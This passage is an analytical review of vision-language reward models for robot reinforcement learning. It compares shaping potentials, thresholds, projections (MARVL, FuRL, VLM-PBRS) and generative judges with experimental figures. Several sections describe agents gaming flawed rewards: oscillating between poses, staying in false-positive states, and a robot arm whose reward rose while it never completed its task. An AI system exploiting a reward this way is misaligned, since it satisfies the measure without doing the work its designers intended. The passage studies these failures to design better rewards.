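On the right-hand side, s, g and s₀ are the embeddings of the current image, the goal prompt and the first image. The first image stays the same for the whole episode, so this is still a valid potential. However, any change in the picture shrinks the penalty. If the camera shift in the five-frame episode lowers the image's similarity to the first frame from 1 to 0.90, the reward for the shift rises from 0.025 to 0.048.

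Before training any agents, Zhang and colleagues tested the potential on six successful episodes from five simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer or stacking cubes. Each episode had four frames, showing the task 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% complete. The potential rose in 13 of the 18 steps from one frame to the next, and it was higher in the last frame than in the first in all six episodes. It rose at every step in only two episodes.

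Random guessing would get 13 or more steps right about 5% of the time, so the potential probably tracks progress to some extent. But the penalty term makes the test easier to pass. The first frame has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself, so any later frame gets a lower penalty. This alone could explain the results of the six direct comparisons, and a failed episode in which the robot knocked everything over might also pass. The lower penalty also helps with the first step of each episode. If all six first steps were correct, the potential got only 7 of the other 12 right, which is about chance. The test includes no failed episodes and no version without the penalty.

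Another method, in which a larger model first describes the picture in words, got 12 of 18 steps right. A one-step difference is too small to rank the two methods on accuracy, but CLIP took about 5 milliseconds per frame and the larger model about 2 seconds. Small objects gave the weakest signal. In the peg-insertion task, the peg was about 7 pixels long in CLIP's input, and this version of CLIP divides an image into 32-pixel squares.

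The reward for training has further terms:

R = r_base + β·A(Φ)·(1 + max(0, ΔΦ)), with A(Φ) = 1/(1 + exp(−10(Φ − 0.7)))

Here ΔΦ is the change in potential since the previous step, and r_base can be either Φ or ΔΦ. The term A(Φ) is a completion bonus, meant to switch on as the potential approaches 0.7.

Neither addition has the form that the shaping theorem requires. Because max(0, ΔΦ) replaces negative changes with zero, the agent isn't penalized when Φ falls, as in the bicycle example. A robot that moved back and forth between two poses would be rewarded for the increase each time, though in this formula the increase only enlarges the bonus slightly. The bonus matters more, because the agent gets it at every step it spends in a high-scoring state. If that state is a false positive, the agent can get more reward by staying there than by finishing the task.

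With raw CLIP scores, however, the bonus would almost never switch on. Even if the image had a similarity of 0.35 to the goal prompt and only 0.5 to the first frame, Φ would be 0.095 and A(Φ) about 0.002. For the kneeling robot, with a similarity of 0.90 to the first frame, Φ is −0.095 and A(Φ) is 0.0004. Zhang and colleagues do not mention rescaling Φ before this step. They first introduce the potential as the similarity between a text description of the scene and the text of the goal. That similarity can plausibly reach 0.7, so the threshold may come from that version.

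Either the program rescales Φ in a way the paper leaves out, or the bonus does next to nothing. The paper reports that performance depends on the weight β, with 0.1 better than 0.05 or 0.2, which would be odd for such a tiny bonus. This favors rescaling, unless the differences are due to chance. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.5 as the default for β.)

Zhang and colleagues added the reward to the simulator's hand-written rewards, which already guide the agent at each step. With it, a four-legged robot learned to walk to a target faster and more reliably. This shows that adding a CLIP signal can help an agent that already has a good reward, but not that it would help one rewarded only for success.

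### A bounded potential for a sparse task reward

That last case is the one Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, studied in June 2026. Their method, VLM-PBRS, doesn't use CLIP. A vision-language model that can answer questions looks at two pictures and decides which is closer to the goal. A small network then learns a score f for single pictures, such that the probability of preferring picture i to picture j is

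P(i over j) = exp(f(i)) / (exp(f(i)) + exp(f(j)))

The potential is a bounded version of this score:

Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−f(s))), and 0 in terminal states

The bound of 0.9 is just below the goal reward of 1. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the potential drops to zero and the agent receives 1 − Φ(s) for the last step, which the bound keeps at 0.1 or more. If the potential could reach 1.2, the agent could receive −0.2 for that step. The optimal policy would stay the same, because the agent would have already received the 1.2 on the way. But an agent that had just reached the goal for the first time would learn to avoid the last step.

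In the experiments, episodes ran for a fixed number of steps and the agent earned a reward of 1 for each step the object was in its goal position, so the bound was probably less important.

Müller and Kudenko compared their method with adding the learned score directly to the task reward at each step. The table shows how often the model picked the right picture and how each method did compared with the task reward alone. Always choosing the same side would be right 49.5% of the time.

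| Task | Correct choices | Score used for shaping | Score added directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Better | Better |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Better | Interfered with learning |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Better | Interfered with learning |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Better | Interfered with learning |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Better | Better |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better | Worse |
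| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better | Worse |

The difference between the last two columns is the clearest practical evidence in this area for the theorem. With similar labels from the same model, the direct reward could make agents settle on a worse policy, even when 70% of the choices were right. Shaping never did worse than the task reward alone, and for pressing a button it beat a hand-written reward that had access to the objects' positions. Each method had only five training runs per task.

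Some of the benefit may have little to do with the model's judgment. In a separate experiment with 20 runs per setting, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave the right answer a fixed share of the time. Agents learned faster when the answers were right at least 60% of the time. When every answer was wrong, agents started slowly but still learned to open the door and ended up ahead of agents without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suspect that shaping makes exploration more efficient even when the answers are wrong. One cause could be the small penalty for staying in a state with a positive potential, which pushes the agent to try something else. LAMP's agents similarly did well after pretraining on Shakespeare.

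A CLIP score could replace the learned one. The softmax share already lies between 0 and 1, so multiplying it by 0.9 gives a potential with the same bound. In the five-frame episode, kneeling and the empty room would both have a potential of 0.79. If the agent also gets a reward of 1 for each step of actual kneeling, walking out of view still wastes time during training, but it is no longer as good as kneeling.

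## Combining transformations, and what none of them can recover

A bounded potential made from a softmax share already combines three transformations, because it compares prompts, rescales the result and rewards the change between frames. Designers can combine the other transformations too, but applying them in a different order can change the reward.

### The order of operations

The order of the transformations sometimes makes no difference. If the threshold comes last, rescaling the score or applying a sigmoid just before it has the same effect as changing the threshold.

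A designer has to subtract the baseline prompt's score before applying the threshold, because the amount subtracted changes from frame to frame. If the designer instead thresholds both similarities at 0.242 and then subtracts one result from the other, only frame 5 of the five-frame episode gets a reward. Frame 4 also shows kneeling, but both of its similarities are below the threshold, so the subtraction gives 0 − 0. Thresholding the contrast accepts both kneeling frames.

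Per-episode normalization works badly with a later threshold, because the best frame of every episode passes even if the robot never kneels.

The order of thresholding and taking frame differences also matters. If the threshold comes first, the agent gets +1 for entering the goal, −1 for leaving it and 0 for staying. If the difference comes first, the agent gets 1 for every step on which the score rises by more than the threshold.

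| Step | What happens | Raw score above 0.242, then difference | Contrast above 0.0139, then difference | Difference in contrast, then above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | The camera shifts, the robot keeps standing | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | The robot crouches | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 to 4 | The robot kneels, the background changes | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 to 5 | The background changes back, the robot keeps kneeling | +1 | 0 | 0 |

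The reward in the last column is positive for both useful movements, but a robot can exploit it by alternating between crouching and kneeling, since it gets 1 each time it kneels and loses nothing when it rises. A robot that kneels slowly, in ten equal steps, gets nothing because each step raises the contrast by only 0.003.

*VLM-AR3L* also penalizes lost progress. A small network, trained on a larger model's judgments, compares the current frame with one from a few steps earlier. The agent gets +1 if the network is confident that the current frame is closer to the goal, −1 if it is confident that the frame is farther away, and 0 otherwise. This removes the simplest exploit, but the agent could still gain reward by approaching the goal quickly and retreating slowly enough to stay below the confidence threshold.

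Such a reward can also favor going around a closed loop, which undiscounted differences in potential can't do because they cancel over a full lap. In one test, the agent had to keep moving clockwise around a loop. Agents trained with the relative reward learned the task, and agents trained with a score for each state did not.

### How MARVL combines them

Zhou and colleagues' MARVL fine-tunes the encoder, splits the task into subtasks, projects the text and image embeddings, and passes the resulting score through a sigmoid. It adds this reward to the sparse task reward with a weight of ρ = 0.05.

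The fine-tuning uses 500 pictures of Meta-World scenes from different camera positions. One copy of CLIP's image encoder learns to encode the scene, and another learns to encode the viewpoint. A third network learns to draw a picture from the scene code of one image and the viewpoint code of another. For example, it might draw an arm above a button as seen from the right, using a scene code from a picture taken from the left. This pushes information about the camera out of the scene code. Another part of the loss keeps the scene code close to the matching text. Training takes about two hours, and only the scene encoder is used afterward.

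For each subtask, the designer supplies a goal prompt such as "robot press button", a baseline prompt ("robot arm"), and pictures of the start and the end. The method then applies the same operation to text and images:

P(x) = α·(part of x along d) + (1 − α)·x

The part of x along the direction d stays the same, and everything else shrinks by a factor of 1 − α. For the text, d is g − b. If both embeddings have length 1, the projected goal prompt simplifies to

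g′ = (1 − α/2)·g − (α/2)·b

The experiments use α = 0.8, which makes this 0.6g − 0.4b, a weighted difference of the two prompts like the one in VLM-RL.

For the images, d is the difference between the embeddings of the end picture and the start picture, s_goal − s_start. The projected image is

s′ = s_start + P(s − s_start)

and the score is the cosine between s′ and g′. Goal-baseline regularization, by contrast, projects the image onto a direction between two sentences. Taking the direction from pictures avoids the assumption that opening a drawer changes the image embedding in the same direction as it changes the text embedding.

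The last step is the gate:

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(score − θ)))

Here κ = 100, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.01. The threshold θ is the 97th percentile of the scores from the first 10,000 steps, when the agent acts at random, so only 3% of those steps would get a reward above 0.5. MARVL's threshold comes almost entirely from failures, so it limits false positives more directly than BiMI's, which is calibrated on successes.

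However, it does so only for the failures that random actions produce. Those steps probably also belong mostly to the first subtask, so the threshold may not suit the scores of later subtasks.

The table shows the results of applying the text projection and the gate to the five frames and the empty room, with g·b = 0.90 and an invented threshold of θ = 0.17. It leaves out the image projection, which would need start and goal pictures.

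| Frame | What it shows | Raw score | After text projection | After gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing | 0.220 | 0.135 | 0.03 |
| 2 | Standing, after a camera shift | 0.245 | 0.152 | 0.14 |
| 3 | Crouching | 0.240 | 0.169 | 0.46 |
| 4 | Kneeling, against a changed background | 0.235 | 0.185 | 0.82 |
| 5 | Kneeling | 0.250 | 0.196 | 0.93 |
| 6 | Empty room | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.00 |

The projection ranks standing, crouching and kneeling correctly. Unlike a two-prompt softmax, it also ranks the empty room last, because weighting the two similarities by 0.6 and 0.4 keeps a fifth of what they share. The gate then spreads the rewards over most of the range from 0 to 1. If the gate had been applied first, to the raw scores, frame 2 would again have ranked above frame 4.

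### The signal-to-noise argument

Zhou and colleagues justify the image projection by splitting each image's displacement from the start into a part along d and a remainder e at right angles to it:

s − s_start = c·d + e

The number c is 0 for the start picture and 1 for the goal picture. After the projection, the displacement is c·d + (1 − α)·e. If c·d is the signal and e is noise, the ratio of their squared lengths rises by a factor of

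1/(1 − α)²

which is 25 at α = 0.8.

The calculation is correct, but it treats all movement along d as signal and all other movement as noise. The projection therefore preserves any camera shift that moves the embedding along d, and it shrinks real progress in another direction to a fifth of its size.

The argument therefore depends on the paper's stated assumption that, within a subtask, c rises on average as the robot makes progress. This can easily fail in the middle of a task. To open a drawer, the arm first has to reach for the handle, and a frame of the arm in front of a closed drawer may look less like the goal picture than the starting frame does. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that necessary intermediate states can look far from the goal, and they use subtasks to keep each stretch short. Checking c at the endpoints can't test the assumption, because c is 0 at the start and 1 at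 the goal by definition.

The reward also has to rise with c, which it roughly does when the goal picture matches the projected text better than the start picture does. Zhou and colleagues expect a suitable model to meet this condition but don't prove that it will. If the encoder ranks the two pictures the wrong way around, the projection only makes the reward fall more smoothly as the robot approaches the goal.

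In their plots of successful runs, the projected reward rises steadily while the raw score fluctuates. This supports the premise along an expert's route, but it provides less evidence about the failed attempts that make up most of early training, when the robot may reach states with a high c far from that route.

In the drawer-opening tests, very large values of α made results vary more between runs. The gain of 1/(1 − α)² alone would favor making α as large as possible, since it grows without limit as α approaches 1.

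### Tests against FuRL and LIV

FuRL, the method of Fu and colleagues, learns its transformation from the agent's own successes and failures. It freezes the encoders and adds a small two-layer network after each. For a frame o⁺ that should score higher than a frame o⁻, the loss is

max(0, r(o⁻) − r(o⁺) + δ)

where r is the similarity after the added networks and δ is a margin. Frames from successful episodes should outscore frames from failed ones, and later frames of a success should outscore earlier ones. Until the first success, the method can rank frames by their distance to a goal picture.

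A misleading score can prevent that first success, as when the gripper stays beside an unopened door. FuRL therefore trains a second agent on the task reward alone. The two agents take turns within an episode and share their recorded experience, so the second can move the robot away from where the first is stuck.

Zhou and colleagues compared MARVL with FuRL, LIV and FuRL's turn-taking alone on eight Meta-World tasks, with five training runs each. MARVL learned faster and reached higher success rates than all three. It matched the benchmark's hand-written reward on pressing a button and closing a window, and outperformed that reward on pushing an object and opening a door.

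The size of MARVL's lead over FuRL and LIV may depend on the weight ρ. Every method used ρ = 0.05, although MARVL's gate can spread its rewards more widely than plain similarities. In Lundgren's experiments, a FuRL reward worked much better with a larger ρ.

Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of MARVL one at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning of the encoder | Worse performance |
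| No projection | Slower learning, but the same final success |
| No subtasks | Slower learning, but the same final success |
| No gate | Slower learning on opening a door, collapse on pressing a button |

The effect of the projection probably depends on the task, since an appendix reports that setting α to 0 on the drawer task also lowered final performance. Still, the gate and the fine-tuning seem to matter more than the projection does. The encoder fine-tuned on Meta-World pictures kept high success rates in a different simulator with another robot arm, while the version without fine-tuning did far worse there.

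The exact form of the gate may matter less than having some filter. Two ways of smoothing the score over time also led to successful learning, though less consistently across tasks.

In addition to a sentence, MARVL needs a picture of each subtask's end state. It uses this picture for the projection, and moves on to the next subtask once the current frame's similarity to the picture exceeds 0.997. The main experiments used pictures collected by hand from the simulator.

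They also tried having a language model write the subtasks and an image editor draw the goal pictures. In a button-pressing task, agents trained with the generated pictures learned faster and performed better in the end, but their results fluctuated more during training.

The comparison does not include an agent rewarded only for similarity to the goal pictures, so it does not show how much of MARVL's success comes from the language.

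### What the encoder does not register

All the score transformations start from embeddings. If two frames have the same embedding, they have the same similarity to every prompt and the same position along every direction. For embeddings that differ slightly, the difference in their similarity to any vector v has an upper limit:

|s₁·v − s₂·v| ≤ ‖s₁ − s₂‖·‖v‖

Magnifying this difference would magnify irrelevant variation too.

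Sometimes the image embedding contains information that is lost only in the comparison with the text. Koishigarina and colleagues found this for the colors of objects. *VLM-AR3L* reports a more extreme case. Given two frames of a robot opening a drawer, CLIP's score was higher for the one closer to the goal only 7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score responds to the difference between the frames, but in the wrong direction. Reversing its sign would give about 93%, but a designer would need labeled frames to know that it should be reversed. MARVL's directions from pictures and FuRL's added networks can, in principle, use information of this kind.

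These transformations help much less when the image embedding barely contains the information, as with the 7-pixel-long peg in the insertion task of Zhang and colleagues. Even if the peg were as wide as it is long, it would cover less than 5% of one of the encoder's 32-pixel patches and about 0.1% of the image. Moving from one-third to two-thirds inserted would shift it by about 2 pixels. This would change the patch slightly, but a small movement of the arm or its shadow changes many more pixels.

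Zhang and colleagues suggest using an encoder with smaller patches. Moving the camera closer should also help, since it would make the peg larger in the image.

The cause of the humanoid's trouble with its arms is less clear. Rocamonde and colleagues' agents struggled with crossed arms and hands on hips, among other poses. Both look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP cannot tell the difference. More work on the prompts and settings brought no major improvement. To test this suspicion, one could label some frames and train a simple classifier on their embeddings. If the classifier recognized crossed arms, a better direction in the embedding space might be enough; otherwise, the next thing to try would be a better encoder or a clearer view.

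A transformation also can't add what the prompt leaves out. Rocamonde and colleagues warn that a single sentence leaves more of the designer's intention unstated as the task becomes more complex.

### Generative reward models

Many reward models published in 2026 use generative vision-language models, which take pictures or video and a question as input and produce text. CLIP turns the picture and the sentence into separate vectors before comparing them. A generative model processes them together, so its answer can depend on details that comparing two vectors would miss.

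The better models judge progress more accurately. In the tests of *VLM-AR3L*, Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the correct drawer frame 84% of the time, and its accuracy across ten tasks ranged from 70% to 91%. But the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored at or near chance on all ten, and CLIP beat it on several.

Generative models also make errors. *RoboReward* (2026) describes two by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. The model gave the top score of 5 to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it, and only 2 to a run in which the robot pulled a drawer open. The small peg also remains a problem. When Zhang and colleagues had a generative model describe the scene, it sometimes called the peg "partially inserted" when the peg was lying on the table. Given a stricter prompt to list only actions that had visibly finished, the model reported none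 in any frame, including frames of completed tasks.

Agents can exploit such errors just as they exploit CLIP's. Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut over a peg, using a generative model's yes-or-no output as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

Researchers have responded with many of the same remedies. In *VLAW*, a fine-tuned model judges whether a robot's run succeeded. On 40 hand-labeled runs, the model answered "yes" for 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of the runs it accepted were failures. Applying a threshold of 0.8 to the probability of "yes" substantially reduced the false positives.

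Gumbsch and colleagues changed the prompt instead. A second model repeatedly rewrites the instruction, and the program keeps a new version if it improves

TNR + 0.01·TPR

on clips from a few demonstrations. TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects, and TPR the share of finished clips that it accepts. The small weight strongly favors avoiding false positives. A perfect prompt scores 1.01, but a prompt that rejects everything still scores 1.00, so the search can get stuck there. They therefore run it several times and keep the best result.

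For placing a can, the new prompt cut the false positive rate from 26.1% to 0, but the true positive rate also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. These rates come from the same demonstrations that the search used. All the demonstrations were successful, so the negative clips show only successful attempts before they were complete, not the mistakes of an untrained robot. Training with the prompts still raised success rates by up to 40 percentage points in simulation.

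Chen and colleagues also use frame differences, with the log-probability of the answer "True" as the progress score. When a robot learns from demonstrations, they weight each step by exp(β·(rₜ − rₜ₋₁)), up to a maximum, so steps that raise the score count more. On one task with a real robot arm, this raised success from 7 out of 10 trials to 10 out of 10.

On 497 successful runs, the rank correlation between their score and frame order was 0.94, compared with 0.32 when the same model wrote its progress estimates as numbers. They note that a score that merely rose with time would also do well on this test, so they separately checked that the score responds to the instruction.

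A high correlation also doesn't guarantee a useful reward. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) continued training a robot policy in simulation with several generative rewards. They fine-tuned one model to estimate progress, another to judge completion, and a third to choose which of two frames is closer to the goal. These outputs correspond to a rescaled score, a thresholded score and a frame difference.

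| Reward | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6 |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7 |
| Progress | 58.9 |
| Completion | 57.0 |
| Comparison of two frames | 56.6 |
| Sum of all three | 55.3 |
| Progress score from *RoboReward* | 53.4 |
| Log-probability score of Chen and colleagues | 51.1 |

Chen and colleagues' score made the policy worse. Its scale may be part of the reason, since log-probabilities have no lower bound. Adding the three rewards also worked less well than using any one alone. The comparison may have had too much influence on the sum, since it ranges from −1 to 1 and the other two from 0 to 1. But each row after the first comes from a single trained policy, and repeated evaluations varied by one to three points, so most of these differences could be chance.

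The gaps were larger on real robots, where Wu and colleagues used progress scores to select recorded runs for the robot to imitate. Success at opening a drawer fell from 46.7% to 18.3% with the original model's scores, but rose to 61.7% with the fine-tuned model's. But the original model did slightly better on pulling a tissue from a box, raising success from 8.3% to 95.0%, compared with 88.3% for the fine-tuned model.

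These judges are mostly small or from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models would probably make fewer errors. But even the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter progress model takes about 0.36 seconds per judgment, while CLIP takes a few milliseconds. Wu and colleagues therefore query the progress model only once every ten steps and repeat the last reward in between, so a robot that drops an object can keep receiving the earlier reward for up to nine more steps.
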